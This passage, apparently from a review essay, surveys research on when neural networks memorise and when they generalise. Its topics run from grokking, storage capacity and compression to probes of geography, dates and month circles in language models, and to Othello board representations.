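A network can keep changing after it gets every training sum right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay, a form of regularisation that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Training can still lower the prediction loss by making the network more confident, but this requires higher scores for the right answers and therefore larger weights, which weight decay penalises. So training gradually strengthens the more *efficient* mechanism, the one that produces a given score with smaller weights, at the expense of the other.

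A table needs more weight for each new sum, but a rule that already covers the sum needs none. The table should therefore be more efficient for very small datasets, and the rule for large ones. They are equally efficient at a *critical dataset size* in between. On paper, the formula became more efficient than the table at 11 entries. The critical size was far larger in Varma and colleagues' networks, which suggests that trigonometry in a transformer is less compact than a nine-character formula on paper.

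The theory makes the surprising prediction that a network that has already generalised should go back to storing answers if training continues on a set of examples below the critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it "ungrokking". As they reduced the number of sums, test accuracy dropped abruptly from near-perfect to almost zero, at a point that did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also looked for stable mixtures of the two mechanisms by training 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, 83% in one example. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

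Zhang (2025) extends the idea to large language models in *Generalization or Memorization*, arguing that the same weights hold both stored cases and general rules, and that the prompt affects which produces the answer. The grokking experiments make this plausible but don't establish it. They used tiny networks on tasks with one clear look-up table and one clear family of rules, and Varma and colleagues stress that their explanation depends on there being no solutions in between. Predicting text, by contrast, draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, each with many partial solutions.

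Researchers also disagree about whether weight size is the right measure. Some have observed grokking without weight decay, though Nanda and colleagues saw this only when they used another form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suspect that the training procedure itself favours efficient solutions. DeMoss and colleagues regard small weights as only one way for a network to be simple, because a network with small weights can still store detail in the fine differences between them.

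### How much a model can store

To tell whether a language model has to find rules, we need to know how large a table it could hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* using text that has no rules. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704, and a network can reduce that number only by storing information about the particular sequence. They added up these reductions across the dataset. As they enlarged the dataset, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. At that rate, a network with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of the random sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from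 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

If the figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token. That is too little to keep more than a tiny part of the training text word for word. But the model could still hold a very large table of facts, such as more than three billion birthdays if it stored nothing else.

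On real text, a saving may come from storage or from knowledge of the language, so the researchers compared each network with a reference model trained on far more text. They counted only the bits that the network saved beyond the reference model's saving. For instance, a correct answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" should not count as memorisation if any good model could work it out. When the dataset was small, networks stored much of it. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This is a case of *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and falls again. One theory, which the researchers propose, is that a network with no room for separate examples has to share information between them.

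Shortage of space cannot be the only cause of generalisation. In experiments from 2017 that Freeborn discusses, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks large enough to memorise completely random labels could still generalise well when trained on real ones.

### Which comes first

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, object to the idea that language models begin by memorising. They invented a language simple enough to calculate exactly how many bits a model needs to encode a sentence if it has learned the grammar perfectly. The language has 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). A sentence consists of one word from each of A to E, in that order, with a U word at the beginning or the end. A model that gives every word equal probability needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence.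 A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but has stored nothing about which sentences were in its training data, needs log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits. If a model encodes its training sentences in fewer bits than that, it must have stored something about those particular sentences.

The grammar allows 100,000 combinations of words from A to E, and the models trained on 50,000 of them. Early in training, the code length fell towards 20.93 bits for both familiar and new combinations in all three sizes of model. The models learned the categories first. Later, the two larger models went below 20.93 bits on familiar sentences but got worse on new ones. At that stage they were losing general knowledge for a small gain. Half of the combinations occurred in training, so even a perfect record of which half would save only one bit per familiar sentence.

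That record takes about 100,000 bits, one for each combination. A rough count of weights from the published architectures, at Morris and colleagues' rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, suggests that the smallest model had too little capacity for the record, the middle one just enough, and the largest plenty. The last column shows how often, late in training, a familiar sentence had a shorter code than a new one; chance would give 50%.

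| Layers and width | Parameters (approx.) | Storage at 3.6 bits each | Familiar sentence shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 numbers per token | 2,000 | 7,000 bits | a little over 50% |
| 2 layers, 32 numbers | 29,000 | 100,000 bits | about 88% |
| 4 layers, 64 numbers | 208,000 | 750,000 bits | nearly 100% |

The two studies' results therefore agree more closely about the end of training than their authors' descriptions suggest. Morris and colleagues mainly compared trained networks across dataset sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each network over time. Both sets of results fit the view that a network with spare capacity will store its examples, given enough training. They conflict about what happens early in training, where the invented language gives clear evidence that generalisation can begin before storage is full.

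The order was reversed in modular addition, where the network learned the table before the rule. The order probably depends on how easily training can find the rule. Each word of the invented language occurs in thousands of sentences, and a small change to its embedding improves the predictions for all of them. The trigonometric algorithm for modular addition helps little until several parts of the network work together.

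### From compression to generalisation

There is a mathematical reason to expect short hypotheses to work on new data. Few of them exist, so it is unlikely that one of them will fit many examples by accident. DeMoss and colleagues use a version of this result by Lotfi and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h) + 2 log K(h) + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where R(h) is the error rate of hypothesis h on new examples from the same source, R̂(h) is its error rate on the n training examples, and K(h) is its length in bits. Nanda and colleagues used about 3,830 training sums. For the 72-bit formula, with δ = 0.05, the square root comes to about 0.11, so the formula should get at least 89% of new sums right. For a table of the 3,830 answers it comes to about 1.8. No error rate can exceed 1, so the result guarantees nothing about the table. It guaranteed nothing about DeMoss and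 colleagues' networks either, even those that had generalised, because their measured complexity was still too high for so few examples.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, avoid measuring the weights. They imagine that Alice sends Bob the labels of a dataset, such as the names of objects in pictures that both already have. They start with identical untrained networks. Alice encodes the first block of labels and sends it, both train on it, and she uses the improved network to encode the next block, and so on. This is called *prequential* coding. Bob ends up with the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent any weights. The *regret* is the total number of bits sent minus the number the final network would need to encode the same labels. It serves as a measure of how many bits it takes to describe the model.

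Modular addition shows why regret distinguishes a rule from a table. A learner that only stores answers incurs a loss of 6.8 bits on every new sum, for a total regret of 87,000 bits. A learner that finds the rule after 4,000 sums incurs about 27,000 bits up to that point and almost nothing afterwards. Both may reach the same final loss on the data, but the second learner's regret is less than a third of the first's.

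Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, and derive a limit on test error from this. The network must fit its training labels well, but its weights must not all but identify those labels, so the theorem doesn't cover strong memorisation. In 540 image classifiers trained on one standard dataset, and 99 on another, the regret correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. The researchers leave language models to future work.

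Compression is therefore evidence of generalisation only when the code length includes the bits needed to describe the model, and only for data from the same source. Low loss on the training text is not enough, because it leaves out those bits. A model that has learned a lot of structure may still do poorly out of distribution because, as Finzi and colleagues note, the structure may be irrelevant to the new task.

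### What moves a domain along the range

The regularity of a domain limits what any learner can achieve. A learner can only memorize birthdays or not know them, but it can find a rule for modular addition. The learner also has to be able to find the regularity. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, yet no learner with realistic computing power can predict its output without the secret starting value. Finzi and colleagues give a more encouraging example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. A learner without enough computing power to simulate every step may instead learn about the patterns that drift across the grid and what happens when they meet. Its model would be larger than the true rules but still not a look-up table.

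A model is more likely to store an individual item if it appears often in the training text, as the example of "went" suggests. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduced more of their training text word for word when passages were repeated more often, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. They also reproduced more when given longer prompts.

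More varied data has the opposite effect. A table of 10,000 different sums is ten times as long as a table of a thousand sums repeated ten times in training, but the rule for addition is the same length in both cases. With enough different sums, Nanda and colleagues' networks showed no delay between learning the training examples and generalising. A developer who knows only the number of tokens about a subject can't tell whether the examples are varied or repeated.

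A model without room for a table may have to share information between cases, but it may also be too small to learn the rule. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models reproduced more of their training text. Larger models also predict new text better, so a gain in size can add both stored cases and general rules.

Regularisation discourages storage. Besides using weight decay, DeMoss and colleagues penalised weight matrices that used many independent dimensions and added random noise to the weights during training, which destroys information held in small differences in their values. This combination produced simpler networks than weight decay alone.

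The effect of longer training depends on the other factors. At epoch 5,000, Nanda and colleagues' network failed on new sums, but with more training it learned to compute them. Wang and colleagues, who used no weight decay, saw the reverse in another invented language, where words of one category always followed words of another. Their largest model had organised its embeddings by category within 300 training steps, but by step 500,000 it no longer gave the right predictions even for an artificial word placed at the exact centre of a category.

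## Places and dates

No rule gives a city's latitude from its name, so a language model has to store something about every place it knows, as it does with birthdays. But one stored position helps to answer many questions. The largest dataset that Gurnee and Tegmark used has 39,585 place names. Recording each position to the nearest degree takes about 16 bits, or some 630,000 bits in all. A table giving the direction between every two places, as one of eight compass points, would need three bits for each of 783 million pairs, about 3,700 times as much. A model with 7 billion parameters could still hold that table in about a tenth of its capacity, if it stores 3.6 bits per parameter as Morris and colleagues' small networks did. So although a map takes far less space, a model this size has enough room to use the table instead.

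### Latitudes and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2. They built three datasets of place names and three of things with dates: historical figures by year of death; songs, films and books by release date; and *New York Times* headlines by publication date. The table gives the results of their linear probes on held-out names, at 60% of the models' depth. The last two columns show a further test, explained below.

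| Dataset | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Proximity error, 70B | Same, with the whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| United States places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
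| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

Accuracy was lowest for New York City, probably because few texts mention places such as the Borden Avenue Bridge. The largest model also had its greatest relative advantage on that dataset. In all six datasets, accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and levelled off. Pythia, a family of smaller open models, did much worse than Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because it trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the latitude in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered accuracy.

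Gurnee and Tegmark themselves described how a probe could produce such a map from a model that has none. Suppose the activations contain one number for each country, which is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 if it isn't. A latitude probe could then give the "Chad" number a weight of 15 and the "France" number a weight of 46. It would put every place at the centre of its country, and the result would look like a map. But the geography would come from the correct answers used to fit the probe, since the model would contain only a list of which places belong to which countries.

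To test this, they refitted the probe many times, each time leaving out every place in one country. A probe that relied on country numbers would have no useful weight for the missing country. For each place, they measured the *proximity error*, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For world places in the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still far better than chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance.

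Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the activations could record membership at several levels. If they record that a place is in the Sahel or in Africa, as well as its country, a probe can place Chad roughly from the weights it learned on Chad's neighbours. Probes performed close to chance on New York boroughs held out of their training data. Their performance hardly dropped on held-out centuries, but most of those have a century in the training data on either side, which makes them easier to fill in than a missing country.

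### The same probes on word vectors

Neighbouring places share languages, currencies and weather, so the same words tend to occur near their names. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of the results this alone could explain. A *static word embedding* gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without running the name through a network, and fitted the same kind of probe to two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, world places and historical figures. With three standard sets of vectors (GloVe, word2vec and fastText), R² on held-out names was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

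Some of the words behind this are easy to interpret. The vectors of eastern places are closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors of western places are closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". The similarity between a place's vector and that of a single word correlates with one of the place's coordinates at up to 0.45.

Two places with the same name have the same average of word vectors. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, fitted to predict the words around links to that article. These vectors are also static, but each belongs to one known place or person. The next table compares the representations on the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out figures that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. The third column shows how well each probe orders places within their own country, where 1 is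 perfect order and 0 is no order.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
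| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors and Llama-2-7B are statistically indistinguishable at predicting year of death. The vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R² for places, as Barenholtz emphasises, but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so predicting the wrong continent for a few places can cancel out much better accuracy elsewhere.

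R² is also a poor test of whether there is a map. Barenholtz compared the probes with an *oracle*, a predictor that is given the true country of each place and always answers with the average position of that country's places in the training set. It scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2. The country alone is therefore enough to outscore every model tested. A similar oracle that is given only the century of a person's death scores 1.00 to two decimal places. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the variation in its predictions within countries had added more error than it removed.

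One of Barenholtz's supporting analyses suggests that the activations contain more local geography than this. It subtracts from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country label can predict. A new probe fitted to the remainder cannot usefully predict absolute position, but within countries its predictions correlate with the true latitudes at 0.55 and with the true longitudes at 0.53. Also subtracting what a linear function of averaged word vectors can predict lowers these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39, so neither source accounts for the local geography that remains. The ordinary probe may do so badly within countries because telling countries apart accounts for nearly all of the error it is trained to reduce.

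Barenholtz repeated the holdout test with whole continents. Every representation's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average position of the held-out places, so R² was negative. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas held out, its median longitude error was about 152 degrees. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, the static vectors again had a negative R², while Pythia and Llama-2 reached 0.11 and 0.19 respectively.

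A linear probe could fail on longitude in this way even if the model had a perfect map. Suppose a model places each longitude at the corresponding angle on a circle, and a researcher fits a probe only to places between 0° and 180° east. The best linear fit uses the cosine of the longitude, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 over that range. New Orleans is at about 90° west, where the cosine is 0, the same as at 90° east, so the probe would put it at the longitude of Bangladesh, 180 degrees off. This argument does not explain the errors in latitude, which does not wrap around. Llama-2's median latitude error was 34 degrees with Europe held out.

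Some evidence suggests that longitude forms a loop in language models. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. They subtracted the vectors of seed examples at opposite ends of a dimension to get an axis, then ranked the other items along it. The ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with true longitude once they moved the meridian from which longitude is counted. This is consistent with a loop, because a straight axis can follow a loop only if the loop is cut at a suitable point.

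Barenholtz claims only that decoding accuracy on held-out names cannot show that language models have world models, not that they lack them. The entity vectors have two advantages over Llama-2, because each name has already been matched to a specific place and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. The largest transformer in the study has 7 billion parameters, and the comparison does not cover experiments that change activations. The comparison in effect tests Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be "learned", with word vectors in place of the raw input. A baseline can matter just as much in a narrow domain. *World Modeling in Transformers* reports an R² of 0.988 for the coordinates of Manhattan intersections in its taxi model, but a network with random weights reaches about 0.5.

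### Why the months form a circle

If vectors built only from word counts contain rough maps, the counts themselves must have the right structure. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what that structure is. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i the frequency of word i. Programs such as word2vec work, in effect, from a table M with the entries

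M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry of M is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. The vectors these programs learn are very nearly the *eigenvectors* of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that M only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue.

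Suppose that M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j. January and February would then appear together as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. Let C(d) be the entry for two months d months apart, going the shorter way round the year. As an invented example, let C(0) = 1 for a month with itself, C(1) = ½ for neighbours, C(2) = ¼, and so on down to C(6) = 1/64.

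Give month m the number cos(30°m), so that the twelve numbers make one complete wave over the year. To multiply this list by M, one adds up all twelve numbers for each month, weighting each by C. The months d places before and after month m together contribute

C(d)[cos(30°(m−d)) + cos(30°(m+d))] = 2C(d) cos(30°d) cos(30°m).

Every contribution contains the factor cos(30°m), and what multiplies it is the same for all months. The result is therefore the original wave times a constant,

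λ = C(0) + 2[C(1)cos 30° + C(2)cos 60° + … + C(5)cos 150°] + C(6)cos 180° ≈ 1.98.

The wave is an eigenvector, and so is the sine wave sin(30°m), with the same eigenvalue. These two waves supply two coordinates for each month,

√(λ/6) × (cos 30°m, sin 30°m),

which place the twelve months on a circle of radius 0.57, in calendar order and 30 degrees apart. Waves with two cycles a year have an eigenvalue of about 0.98 and give a second circle of radius 0.41, on which the months go round twice. Faster waves are weaker still. In three dimensions, the second circle bends the first into the rim of a saddle. Other numbers for C would change the sizes of the circles but not their form.

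Real counts are less regular, but they follow the same pattern. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the test on a sample of 17 million words. The average for each distance accounted for 87% of the variation between individual pairs of months. The similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.96, against 0.35 with the months shuffled. The static vector for "May" is out of place because the word is also a verb. In Gemma, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

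The circle reflects more than which months people mention together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every entry for a pair of months to its chance value, as if months appeared together no more often than chance predicts. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order (the test left out "May"). The vectors also reproduced the deleted month-to-month statistics quite closely.

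The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i has its own season t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i|t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Two words then co-occur according to how far apart their seasons are, even if neither names a month. The strength of the yearly wave grows with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries that link months to months hardly disturbs it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

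### Years, maps and the night sky

Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the waves do not have to return to their starting value. The slowest wave rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest and gives a rough date by itself. A linear probe can add faster waves to correct that estimate. In the idealised version of the theory, the squared error of the best probe using r components is at most proportional to 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places. Halving this limit takes twice as many components for dates but four times as many for places. That fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a dozen or so components put names in roughly the right order, while accurate coordinates required many more.

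Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on the 48 contiguous American states. They assumed that co-occurrence falls with distance and calculated the resulting patterns across the map. The strongest patterns varied slowly from coast to coast or from north to south, and the researchers found similar ones in word vectors and in Gemma. Gemma's strongest pattern, however, separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

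Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, extended this to larger models and a curved map. They gave seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, phrases such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In all but one model, a linear fit to a few main components of the activations recovered each object's position on the celestial sphere from the other objects alone. The best R² was 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the model, and the lowest median error was 12 to 21 degrees. A flat chart with a cut at one edge did not fit the activations. The sphere was prominent only when the prompt asked what was nearby, and it almost vanished from the main components with general prompts about a star's age or discovery.

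Storan and colleagues derived this sphere from the same kind of symmetry. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the vectors should consist of *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The first three are the coordinates of a point on the sphere. In five of the seven models they also found the finer harmonics that the theory predicts. They then built word vectors from four old stargazing guides, 131,000 words in all, and obtained a blurred sphere. Its average similarity to the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the activations of Mistral Large 2 and 0.22 for shuffled objects. They estimated from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as sharp as the model's. But they had picked these four guides out of 24 astronomy books because their word counts correlated with true angles.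 In a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long, that correlation was practically zero, so the result shows only that some text contains the sphere.

### Inherited from text, or learned through it

These findings support two readings. One is that the map is only a by-product of the vocabulary that nearby places share. The other is that the network learns about a real variable through the statistics of text, because facts about the world shape which words appear together. People write "ski" near "December" because it snows in winter, so anything that compresses the co-occurrence counts efficiently will recover the time of year.

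Static word vectors are neither a pure rule nor a look-up table. Their hidden variable is a blend of when something happened and how people write about it. Barenholtz puts them on the side of "superficial statistics", but they do more than store pairs of words. GloVe compresses a word's co-occurrence counts with up to 400,000 other words into 300 numbers, and Karkada and colleagues' vectors correctly ordered months whose links had been deleted, which a list of pairs could not have done. The vectors also follow the text where it departs from the calendar. The curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so many articles about them.

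Both readings predict an accurate map where text and geography agree, so distinguishing them requires cases where text and geography disagree. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose true location or date differs from what their names and the words usually found near them imply. Cayenne would be an example, because it is the capital of French Guiana, where people speak French and pay in euros, but it lies on the coast of South America. If the map is a summary of vocabulary, it should place Cayenne too close to Europe. An invented town would be a stricter test, because its name has no history of co-occurrence. If a prompt places the town 200 kilometres east of Cayenne, a model that works with positions should give the name activations from which a probe fitted only to real places can decode that location.

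Karkada and colleagues made their deletion in a table of counts. Researchers could also change the training text itself, by training a small transformer on text in which no passage mentions two cities together and checking whether it still forms a map. If it did, the model could not have stored the map as a list of pairs, but it still might not use the map. Williams's test, which pulls a layer's geometry towards the facts or towards the statistics, addresses both questions at once.

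### Whether models use the coordinates

The existing interventions on geography are less decisive. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some that respond to the location or date of many kinds of named things. They gave Llama-2-7B a prompt stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and set a time neuron to a series of values. Changing the value changed the model's prediction of the next digit, and hence of the decade. When they switched off a space neuron, one of the worst-affected predictions was "Europe" in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there. These neurons affect the output, but one that helps to predict "Europe" may record which continent a place is in rather than its position. When they switched off the time neuron, the worst-affected predictions were mainly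 words in song and album titles, and only a few were dates.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed whole patterns of activations in two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. As Williams describes the experiment, they pushed the activations for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from those that a probe associated with its true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models significantly worse at completing "Tokyo is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learn and use an internal model of space. Williams objects that models trained only to predict text shouldn't be judged by whether their answers are true. The loss of accuracy shows that the activations matter, but it doesn't show that the models now treated Tokyo as being somewhere else.

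Researchers have come closer to testing a specific prediction with scenes described in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing a model's representation of where objects are in a scene changed its answers as intended in 446 of 600 cases, but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". This differs from the position of a city such as Tokyo, which a model has to get from its weights because the prompt doesn't give it.

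The most detailed tests concern days and months, all in Llama 3.1 8B. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32. When they moved the activations from Tuesday to Friday along the curve, the most probable answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday. When they moved them in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. So the shape of the curve affects what the later layers compute. But the model has already worked out its answer by layer 28, so the experiment shows that the answers are arranged in a circle, not that the model finds an answer by moving around it.

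*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February. The months form a circle in the activations at the month's own token, so the model could instead rotate August halfway round, but it doesn't. At the prompt's last token, the sum is present at layer 18, several layers before any circle appears there. The researchers also copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into prompts for ordinary sums. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted number (14 in this example) or that number plus 100, and it never answered with a month.

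In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between two days on the circle have a meaning, so that a point halfway from Wednesday to Thursday might stand for late on Wednesday. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" along the circle. The predicted hour hardly changed, although an equally large push off the circle shifted it by one or two hours. When they moved the activation steadily round the circle at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. The circle therefore behaves like seven separate states in the right order. That is enough for weekdays, but a map of places would also have to work between its known points.

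Nobody in these studies moved a real place to new coordinates and checked whether its neighbours, climate and time zone changed together. They should if the model relies on one coordinate system for all three, but if it relies on a collection of separate memberships, editing one should leave the others unchanged. The outcome can't be taken for granted, given what Berdnikov and Liokumovich found for the night sky. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the one model in which they found hardly any sphere, could state the coordinates of more than 70% of the objects to within one degree. The models with a clear sphere were about as accurate when asked directly, although their spheres were off by at least 12 degrees. The precise figures must therefore come from something other than the map that the probe found.

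## Othello and chess

Researchers can edit a network's representation of a game board and check the consequences exactly, because the rules fix the position after every move and the legal replies to it, even for positions that no real game could reach. Nobody can list everything a language model should write differently after someone changes a city's location in its activations. Board games also allow the training text to consist of moves alone, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for these reasons. Some chess notations write a move as two squares, such as e2e4, so researchers can end a prompt with "e2" to test whether the model predicts a legal destination for the piece on e2.

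### A network trained on Othello moves

Othello is simpler than chess. Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of eight rows (A to H) and eight columns (1 to 8), which starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn. The list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but not the colour of each disc, which can change many times.

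In 2022, Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. They also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. It never saw those games, so it can't have memorized them, but it could have memorized smaller patterns, since those in the missing quarter of the games also occur in the rest.

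Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% in the network trained on random games and 9.4% in the one trained on championship games. Nonlinear probes on the untrained network misclassified about 25%, so most of the computation must have happened in the trained network and not in the probe.

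To test whether the network used this board, the researchers chose a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite colour. They had to repeat this in each later layer, because later layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the edited board's legal moves with the same number of the network's most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missing. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, which a store of positions from the training games would therefore not contain. On these boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

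### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move, and a linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly. With the labels black, white and empty, a linear probe reached only 75%, roughly the score of a probe that finds every empty square and guesses the colours of the rest.

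A linear probe cannot determine whether a disc is black or white from whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a sum such as am + bt + c. This sum would have to be positive in both cases where the disc is black and negative in both where it is white. Adding the two black cases gives 2c > 0, and adding the two white cases gives 2c < 0, so no such probe exists. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

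The relative labels also suit the game. A pattern of discs that makes a move legal for Black makes the same move legal for White if you swap all the colours. With "mine" and "yours", one version of each pattern works for both players.

The linear code made editing much easier. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a chosen square to the activations in every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. They also traced how the network finds the empty squares. Its first attention layer collects the squares already played, which is enough for a probe to tell occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy. The network needs several more layers to compute who owns each disc.

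### One rule for one column

The network has to work out who owns each disc by computing the combined effect of all the moves in a few parallel steps. Nanda and colleagues point out that it can't replay the game one move at a time, as a person would, because that would take about 60 layers and it has eight.

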